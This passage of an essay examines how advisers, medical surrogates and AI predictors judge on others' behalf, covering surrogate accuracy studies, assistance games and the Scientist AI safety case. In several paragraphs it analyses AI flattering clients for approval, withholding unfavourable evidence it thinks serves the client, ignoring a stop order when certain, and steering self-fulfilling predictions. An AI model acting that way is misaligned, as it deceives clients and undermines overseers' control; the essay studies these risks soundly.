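where x is 1 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails. If she thinks the probability is 70%, she can expect $79 for saying so and only $70 for claiming to be certain. If she has read nothing and says 50%, she gets $75. If some reading would leave her 90% sure one way or the other, she can expect $91, so she will do the reading as long as it costs her less than $16 worth of effort.

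This rule works because the trial eventually has a result, whereas a ranking of research questions by significance has nothing similar to check it against. The charity could pay the consultant according to how much its trustees agree with her ranking, but then she would do best by guessing their first reactions or persuading them to agree, even if the trustees had overlooked something.

Advisers can also distort their advice when they want the same thing as the client. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) analyse an adviser who has the same preferences as the decision maker but different beliefs about the facts. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to find evidence and the more selectively she discloses it.

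Suppose a consultant and a charity both want to help as many malaria patients as possible. She thinks there is a 70% chance that a vaccine would do this better than a drug, while the charity puts the chance at 30%. She expects evidence to support her view and change the charity's mind, so she has a reason to look for it. A result three times as likely if the vaccine is better than if the drug is would raise the charity's estimate to 56%, and she would gladly report it. A result twice as likely if the drug is better would lower her own estimate to 54% and the charity's to 18%. She would still favour the vaccine, so she would be tempted to withhold that result for the patients' sake.

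In an earlier version of the paper, Che and Kartik (2007) describe two motives the adviser has for gathering evidence. One is what they call "persuasion", and the other is to avoid prejudice, since a charity that hears nothing from her may suspect that she is hiding bad news. They conclude that a decision maker with many advisers to choose from should pick one who disagrees with the decision maker at least somewhat. They also find that letting the adviser make the final decision can discourage effort, because she then has nobody to persuade, so the decision maker should keep it.

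An AI system with no use for money or reputation would not have its judgment distorted by wanting them, though it might still have leanings from training. It might also lack a motive to be careful, which matters less for some kinds of care than for others. People need a motive partly because careful work is tiring and they would rather do something else. A program that scores proposals one at a time applies the same procedure to the fortieth as to the first, whether or not anyone rewards it. But it won't check whether a criterion is missing unless its designers build in that check or give it an aim that makes checking worthwhile.

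Designers can also reintroduce a distortion by accident. If they reward a model whenever clients approve of its advice, it may learn to flatter clients as a consultant might, even though it isn't seeking another contract.

### Deciding as the patient would

Relatives who make medical decisions for an unconscious patient usually care without being paid. They are supposed to follow the standard of substituted judgment, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the claim is that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. A surrogate therefore has to put aside her own wishes for the patient, as *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* points out.

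Researchers usually test surrogates by asking people who are still competent what treatment they would want in a hypothetical medical scenario, and asking their surrogates to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

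Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know the individual patient. In a later study of stroke scenarios, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the surrogates predicted that they would. Two groups answering yes that often would agree about 95.1% of the time even if someone had paired them at random. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

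kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates identified only one of them. A ranker could likewise agree with a charity on nearly every question because most charities would give the same answers, and still know little about what this one cares about.

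Surrogates seldom realise how often they are wrong. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners had also answered questions about the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and 41.8% were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die. Still, those who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more, out of three questions, than those who said they knew little.

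### When surrogates substitute their own wishes

When people wrongly predict someone else's treatment choices, their errors often match their own wishes. In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007), people were wrong about their spouse's preferences 13% of the time for a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% of the time for one involving physical pain, and they tended to project their own preferences onto the spouse. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at wrong predictions about seriously ill patients. Of 144 surrogates who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would choose a longer life or relief from pain, 88.4% had done so.

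If a surrogate's own wish were unrelated to her wrong prediction, the two would still match about half the time when there are only two options, so the evidence for projection is much stronger for the choice between longer life and pain relief. Neither figure shows that projection is always a mistake. If a couple would make the same choice in 75% of scenarios, a wife who always assumed her husband agreed with her would be right 75% of the time, which is better than the average surrogate. Projection does the most damage when the client is unusual, which is also when the client most needs an accurate prediction.

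Explicit instructions don't entirely prevent the problem. In October 2026, Nicholas and colleagues published a survey of nearly 6,000 people, who read about an unconscious 85-year-old and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that people who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Even when the patient had left a written directive requesting treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. They knew what the patient had asked for, so ignorance can't fully explain the difference. They may have thought that the directive no longer served the patient, or that life with dementia was not worth prolonging.

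Surrogates also don't always act on their predictions. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) describes research in which people predicted that others would take about as much risk as they would, but took less risk when choosing for others. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, thought more about the patient's well-being than the patient's preferences. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) objects that the accuracy studies miss how surrogates actually decide, and compares the studies to *The Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guessed each other's answers.

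This objection is fair, but it makes affection look even less reliable as a guarantee of faithfulness. A daughter who can't bear to lose her father has a strong reason to take care over his treatment, but also a strong interest in keeping him alive. She may know that he would refuse a ventilator and ask for one anyway. Her love doesn't tell her what he wants, and it can make acting on what she knows harder. A predictor with no attachment to him wouldn't face that conflict, although its prediction could still be wrong.

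### Statistical predictors of what patients want

The philosopher Annette Rid and the bioethicist David Wendler formally proposed such a predictor in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their circumstances, attitudes and treatment preferences, then use the correlations to estimate what a particular unconscious patient would want.

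Eleven years later, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first such predictor trained with machine learning. They trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. One used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and the third also used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

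That is a modest but real achievement. In the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, a rule that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, only seven points below the best model. The models' lead over the partners is therefore due as much to the partners' limited knowledge as to what the models learned.

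Critics of population-level predictors object that predicting a patient's wishes from her age and religion, even accurately, doesn't respect her as an individual, because it ignores her own reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond by proposing a language model trained further on material from the patient's own life, such as interviews, emails and medical records. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that if the patient left good evidence of her wishes, the doctors can use it directly, and if she didn't, the model has nothing useful to learn from.

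The dilemma seems to leave out a common middle case, where hints are scattered across thousands of messages and no relative has time to collect them. But it correctly implies that personal data help only to the extent that they are relevant to the decision. For example, a funder's emails about office furniture would add little to a model of what research the funder values.

Starke and Ralf Jox, who both worked on the Swiss predictor, had earlier argued that a language model can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could cite evidence, such as an email in which a man whose friend's father could no longer communicate after a stroke wrote that he would never want to live that way. This is a good answer if the patient anticipated the situation, but his reason matters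 more if he didn't, for instance if a new implant let stroke patients communicate by typing.

The evidence for personal models is better outside medicine. Earp and colleagues describe simulations of 1,052 people, built from interviews, that reproduced their survey answers with about 85% accuracy. They suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would match only about 68% of their answers, the same as the average for surrogates.

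The patient usually can't confirm a prediction when the decision has to be made. Earp and colleagues note that even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. They also accept the philosopher Ben Schwan's point that a predictor should aim at what fits the patient's values, not at what she would actually choose. A man with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save his life, although he wants very much to live. Aiming at his values is more worthwhile, but the prediction is harder to verify because his past refusals are no longer straightforward evidence. A ranker faces the same difficulty with the trustees who keep misreading a budget form.

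Some surrogates wouldn't want even an accurate predictor of the patient's preferences to make the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using one, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

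A system can also mention a patient's wishes without giving them much weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports a small pilot in which four language models always acknowledged the patient's wishes but changed their recommendations only modestly.

### A system whose only objective is someone else's

The predictors so far make a guess from whatever data they have. Computer scientists have also described a system with a reason to find out more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the reward

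R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ (theta) represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each value that θ might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

The robot and the human share a reward, and both do better when the robot knows what the human wants. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, without either being told to. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) emphasises that the human therefore has an incentive to behave informatively, which a person acting alone would not have.

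How much a ranker should learn from a person's choice depends on why the person made it. Suppose a ranker thinks there is a 60% chance that a foundation cares most about relieving illness and a 40% chance that it cares most about deep explanations. A trustee then picks a malaria project. If trustees would pick it 80% of the time when they care most about illness and 40% of the time otherwise, the ranker's 60% should rise to 75%. But if she picked it as an example to teach the ranker, she would have avoided an ambiguous one. The probabilities of her picking it might then be 90% and 10%, and the ranker's 60% should rise to 93%. A ranker that mistook an ordinary choice for a teaching example would be 93% confident when it should be 75% confident. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that a robot's change of belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as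 on the action it observes.

### When asking is worth the cost

The ranker can also ask the client. Suppose it has to choose project A or project B and is 60% confident that the client prefers A. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, so choosing A without asking has an expected score of 0.6. If the client answers truthfully, asking guarantees a match, which scores 1 minus a deduction for the burden of asking, including the client's time and annoyance. Asking is therefore better if the deduction is less than 0.4.

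More generally, if the ranker's confidence in its best guess is p, a reliable answer is worth 1 − p, and an unreliable one is worth less.

| Confidence that the client prefers A | Chance that the answer is right | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.05 |

In the third case, asking the client is worthless because she is no more likely to be right about her own preference than the ranker already is. This could happen if someone asked a busy trustee about two projects she had never heard of.

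This gives a system a reason to take care even without a fee, a reputation or pride in its work. It checks because a mistake would be bad by the client's measure. But how well this works depends on how accurately the system estimates its own ignorance. Suppose asking lowers the score by 0.1, and the ranker is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time at that confidence level. It will not ask, and will average 0.6 instead of 0.9. Couples could make the same mistake. Meier and colleagues suggest that people who think they know their partner's wishes may see little need to discuss them.

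The ranker can also be wrong about which answers are possible. If it considers only relief of illness and depth of explanation, but the foundation also wants new research tools, asking which of the first two matters more won't reveal the third. The ranker can see value in asking an open question only if it assigns some probability to an aim it hasn't thought of.

An unconscious patient can't answer questions, so a system advising her doctors would have to rely on what it learned earlier. Assistance games also assume that the human knows what she wants. If a foundation hasn't decided what it wants, its answer may create a preference rather than reveal one. That is a reason to return undecided comparisons openly to its members instead of guessing.

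### Whose aim it is

A system that played an assistance game perfectly would adopt its client's aim and have no interest of its own in the research. It would prefer a malaria study to a study of prime numbers only to the extent that it thought the client did. If the client wanted something different, the system would choose differently once it found out.

One could object that the reward belongs to the system too, so seeing the client satisfied is the system's own preference. This has some force, because the system holds its aim differently from a consultant. If the foundation dismisses the accountant, she stops working on its behalf. An assistance game has no rule that ends the engagement, so an order to stop is only more evidence about what the client wants. A system that is unsure will usually take the order seriously, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a robot that loses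 confidence after observing a human's actions and typically chooses not to act. But a system already certain of the client's wishes would learn nothing from the order and might carry on, even though its aim still concerned only what the client wants.

Sharing the client's aim doesn't guarantee candour either. The adviser that Che and Kartik describe wants what the decision maker wants but still has reason to withhold evidence. Assistance games typically avoid this problem by assuming that both players start from the same probabilities, but a charity and its ranker might not. If the ranker were more confident than the trustees that a vaccine would work, it might leave out an unfavourable trial in the belief that this served their aim. The charity would need the ranker to report the trial even when it expected the trustees to draw the wrong conclusion.

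## Whether the ranking system needs a goal

A system in an assistance game pursues its client's aim, whereas the Scientist AI is meant to have no aims at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* because they fear that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems that pursue goals. The system would generate theories to explain its data and answer questions by averaging over them, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is trying to build it.

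A funder might well want such a system to rank research questions, so it matters whether ranking them well takes a goal.

### Prediction without preference

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. They want the Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness.

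They think this is possible because the laws of physics already work that way. An apple falls according to those laws even if it will hit someone, and we could learn a lot about apples from a good simulation that didn't favour any outcome. This makes it plausible that accurate prediction doesn't require preferences. The analogy is less help with ranking, because a simulation doesn't determine which apples are worth simulating.

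Human writing is full of preferences, and a system that learns from it might pick them up. The designers address this by labelling the data, so that a sentence such as "red is the best colour" is entered as a record that a certain person said so on a certain date. The system then has to explain why the person said it, and whether the claim is true is only part of the explanation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio says that such records are usually the only evidence of what people actually want.

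A ranker built this way would treat a charity's concerns as a hidden cause of what its trustees say, and infer them as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. If a trustee praised her friend's project, the ranker could attribute some of the praise to friendship. The citation judge could not separate a choice from the reasons for it in this way.

### What the safety case assumes

In LawZero's July 2026 safety case for the system, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. Their main requirement, which they call consequence invariance, is that training must never reward or penalise the predictor for what happens in the world after people see its answers. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own, but nobody may select it because its answers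 have good effects, or even because they later prove accurate.

Under their assumptions, they prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even after a safety filter has withheld the answers that are risky by the predictor's own estimates. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the training target about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

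The proof takes only a few lines if we assume C exists, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that filters a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies per user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. The theorem rightly doesn't assume independence, since a single flaw could cause thousands of similar errors. In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that R is small.

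The argument also assumes that the predictor's starting beliefs and data are neutral, and that its factual statements mean what people take them to mean. Even an ideal predictor, which would draw the right conclusions from the data, might miss a danger that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They also specify what labelling the data must achieve, but don't give a finished method.

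The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most for ranking. A predictor that slightly overrated research on computers in every list probably wouldn't cause the kind of catastrophe the theorem is about. The safety case could therefore succeed completely, and a funder could still get a biased ranking.

Its accuracy argument is also limited, because Bengio and colleagues offer guarantees only for claims that are definitely true or false, and they don't promise that the predictor will find the moral truth. "Malaria matters more than prime numbers" may not be definitely true or false. A funder could instead ask whether most of the trustees would choose the malaria project tomorrow, which does have a definite answer. But if the funder asked what the trustees would be curious about after a perfect discussion, Magnus's doubts about ideal deliberation would apply again, because there may be no fact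 for the predictor to find.

### Choosing experiments by information

The Scientist AI would not seek out new knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories explained all the data equally well, it would average over them without trying to settle which is right. In a talk called *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) likewise describes a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments but whose understanding people could later use to plan them.

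The 2025 proposal explains how. The system would estimate how much each possible experiment would tell people about which theory is right, and people would then carry out the experiments or simulate them. The standard formula for this expected information gain is

gain(e) = the sum, over all theories t and results o, of P(t) × P(o | t, e) × log₂ [P(o | t, e) / P(o | e)]

Here P(t) is the probability of theory t before the experiment, P(o | t, e) is the probability that experiment e gives result o if t is true, and P(o | e) is the probability of o averaged over all the theories. An experiment scores well when rival theories predict different results.

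Suppose a malaria parasite resists a drug either by pumping it out or by changing the molecule the drug attacks, and the two theories are equally likely. Researchers could block the pump and see whether the drug works again. If the chance of this is 90% under the pump theory and 10% under the other theory, the experiment has an expected information gain of 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A decisive experiment would yield 1 bit. Measuring the parasite's length would yield nothing if both theories predicted the same length.

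Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate these gains from invented examples. To make each example, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to its probability, and draws a result that the theory predicts. Another network learns to propose experiments, choosing more informative ones more often. The training uses only the system's own model of the world, so it doesn't reward the network for anything that happens in a real laboratory.

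### Ten bits of sand

Expected information gain measures how much people would learn, whatever the subject. Suppose the number of sand grains on a beach is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values. An exact count would yield log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If a treatment has an even chance of working, a conclusive trial would yield log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A system that chose by information gain alone would choose the sand count over the trial.

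Limiting the system to information about theories would exclude the number of grains, which isn't a theory, but it would still allow 1,024 theories about how the wind had sorted the grains on that particular beach. A designer who left those theories off the list because nobody cares about them would already be applying a standard of significance.

Decision theorists use another measure, the value of information, which is the expected improvement in people's decisions from knowing the answer. Suppose 1,000 patients are waiting for the treatment. It would save 40 of them if it works, and its side effects would kill 10 if it doesn't. Without a trial, the doctors' best choice is to treat everyone, which saves 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10, or 15 lives on average. After a trial, they would treat patients only if the treatment worked, which saves 0.5 × 40, or 20 lives on average. The trial is therefore worth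 five lives on average, and the sand count is worth nothing because it changes no decision.

This puts the two in the right order, but only because someone decided to count lives. The same calculation would give no value to a conjecture about prime numbers, since proving it may not change any decision either. To rank the conjecture above the sand, the ranker also needs a weight for what people are curious about, which no formula for information provides.

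### Where the weights go

If people have to supply the weights, whether this gives the system a goal depends on where the weights enter. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the ordinary way to match the data has no preference, but that one whose designers put double the weight on one class does.

Counting some errors double distorts the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the evidence gives a treatment a 40% chance of working, and training counts errors on treatments that work twice as heavily as errors on those that don't. The classifier then minimises its penalty by outputting 2 × 0.4 / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6), or about 57%. Its designers may have had a good reason for the weighting, such as not wanting to miss a cure, but anyone who reads the figure as a forecast will overestimate the treatment's chance of working.

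The trustees' weights could instead go into the data, as a record of what the trustees said they cared about. The predictor would still put the treatment's chances at 40%. It could also estimate how the trustees would weigh lives saved against a deeper understanding of the parasite. A short program could then combine these weights with the forecasts and sort the list. If the trustees changed their minds about what matters, the order might change, but the 40% should not. We could therefore test whether human values have leaked into a system's beliefs by changing the weights and checking whether any forecast changes that shouldn't.

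Taken literally, Fornasiere and colleagues' definition may imply that the predictor and the sorting program together still prefer some outcomes to others. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not, and they want any goals to be in code that people can inspect. But a program that sorts one list hardly pursues anything. It applies the trustees' preferences without holding them, much as the Catholic expert applied rabbinical law.

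Choosing the right weights is harder than deciding where in the system to put them. The safety filter needs a definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. A rougher definition is enough for their purposes because it affects only the filter, whereas a ranker's entire order depends on its weights. Rough weights would do the most damage if developers trained a model to write high-scoring proposals, since it would learn to exploit whatever the trustees forgot to mention.

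### One ranking or ten years of research

A charity can get a ranking the same day it asks for one. But running a malaria programme for ten years involves goal-directed commitment in the full sense, because someone has to notice that the top-ranked trial has recruited no patients, find another hospital, check whether an early result held up, and go back to the trustees when a new vaccine changes what they hope for.

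The Scientist AI is designed to have no goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs a lasting internal state to keep track of its goal, so they want the system to answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. They warn that feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent.

The charity could keep records of past work in its own files. Each January, its staff would enter the past year's results and ask for a new ranking. They could list "finish the drug trial" as an option, with only the remaining cost. This would help keep a ranker with no memory from putting a drug first one year and a vaccine the next, which would leave both unfinished. Suppose finishing the drug trial would save an expected 100 lives for $1 million, and starting a vaccine trial would save 120 for $4 million. If the charity wants to save the most lives for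 its money, the half-finished trial ranks first because it saves more lives per dollar, and the ranker needs no commitment to last year's plan to rank it there.

The ranking system would not detect that nobody had asked about the trial for 18 months, or find out unprompted that the trustees had changed their minds. It could calculate which question to the trustees would be most informative, using the same formula as for experiments, but a person or another program would have to decide to ask that question. A program that did this year after year, phoning trustees and chasing late results, would have an adopted aim. A long research agenda therefore seems to need a person or program committed to it, but this need not be the part that makes the predictions.

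### Who does the looking

Critics doubt that inquiry can be divided like this. They say a good scientist has to seek information actively, and that a system that only studies what others have collected will fall behind. For example, villages with more bed nets may have more malaria, because people buy nets where there are many mosquitoes. Records of nets and fevers alone would also fit the theory that nets cause malaria. Giving nets to some villages at random would settle the matter, but that requires someone to run the experiment.

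A system can learn from interventions it didn't make. The medical literature contains many randomised trials, and a predictor trained on them might be able to predict what bed nets do. This helps less with a new kind of question, because nobody will have run the trial.

Bengio and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the part of the system that predicts need not be the part that acts. People or a separate program can run the experiments, search databases and bring back the results. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this program as auditable code, with a guardrail that withholds answers rated too risky. Under the safety case, such a program may use a tool to make the answer to the current question more accurate, but the program's success must not be measured by its effects on the world. Looking up how many people caught malaria last year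 would clearly be allowed, but whether interviewing the trustees would be is less clear, since an interview can change what they think.

The reply successfully defends the predictor, but it concedes the critics' main point, that somebody has to do the seeking. The arrangement may also be slow if people have to approve each step. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, says that until recently the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI was that the world wants agents. Bengio now plans to make an agent by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, so the goal would come from the question. The July safety case doesn't cover this agent, and Wiblin reports that critics doubt that the approach will work so well in practice or arrive in time to matter.

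A company that wants software written overnight may have little patience with a system that waits for people. A research funder loses less by waiting, because its grant rounds already take months and its staff already visit laboratories and talk to trustees.

### Rankings that come true

A predictor with no goals can still change what it predicts, as the citation judge might if funders relied on it. A respected ranking could even change what researchers care about, because people who have spent years on a question often come to value it. Suppose a ranker wants to put first whichever of two malaria questions most researchers will favour in five years, and its choice would affect them as follows:

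| What the ranker publishes | Researchers who favour the drug-resistance question in five years | Researchers who favour the mosquito question |
|---|---|---|
| Drug resistance first | 70% | 30% |
| Mosquitoes first | 35% | 65% |
| No ranking | 45% | 55% |

Either ranking would prove correct, so the ranker can't choose between them on accuracy. More data about the researchers wouldn't help, because the ranker already knows exactly how they would respond.

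Bengio and colleagues express the requirement for a consistent prediction as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q gives the predictor's probability for an outcome y in circumstances x, and "do" means that someone actually releases the prediction q. The prediction should still be the predictor's best estimate once it has taken account of people reading it. Several values of q may satisfy this, or none. If researchers rushed to whichever question came first, answered it and lost interest, no ranking would prove correct.

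Bengio and colleagues also give an example in which a point moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. If a predictor announces a chance of a rightward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. The predictor could therefore steer the point without making a wrong forecast. Consequence invariance stops it from steering towards a spot on one side, because it must treat left and right as mirror images, but it could still draw the point back to the centre from both sides. A ranker with no favourite subject might similarly draw researchers towards what most of them already do.

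The danger would be greater if developers rewarded a ranker for how well its lists matched people's opinions ten years later. The ranker could score well by making those opinions easier to predict, for instance by getting everyone interested in the same few topics. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive, but it doesn't provide a way to choose which of two self-fulfilling rankings to publish.

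The safety case leaves the choice to a separate program with explicit criteria that people can audit, such as picking the prediction with the lower risk of harm. Risk of harm would rarely separate two malaria questions. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the prediction that commits least about the future. In the example, this might put mosquitoes first, because a 65% majority is closer to an even split than a 70% one. The rule would break the tie, but the size of the majority has no bearing on which question is more worth pursuing. The ranker could instead show the trustees both rankings and their likely effects, and let them choose the outcome they want.

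Another remedy is to predict what researchers would value if they never saw the ranking. In the table, 55% would favour the mosquito question in that case, so it would go first. Bengio and colleagues propose questions of this kind, in which the system supposes that its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. The prediction is hard to check because once researchers have read a ranking, nobody can observe what they would have thought without it. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. A funder could make some progress by sealing a few rankings, chosen at random from many fields, and later comparing them with what people in those fields came to value.

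This remedy can also discard good reasons for changing one's mind. Suppose many researchers learn from the ranker's explanation that resistance is spreading to a second drug, and therefore decide that the drug-resistance question is more urgent. A prediction of what they would have thought without the ranking would ignore what they had learned. It might be better to predict what they would value if they knew the same facts but hadn't seen the order. A funder could create these conditions by publishing the evidence, asking researchers for their views, and then releasing the ranking, though its choice of evidence would influence them too.

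The remedy becomes harder to apply over time. Without ten years of annual rankings, researchers might have studied other subjects and trained other students. The ranker would know little about what those hypothetical researchers would value, and it isn't obvious why a funder should prefer their judgement to that of actual researchers.
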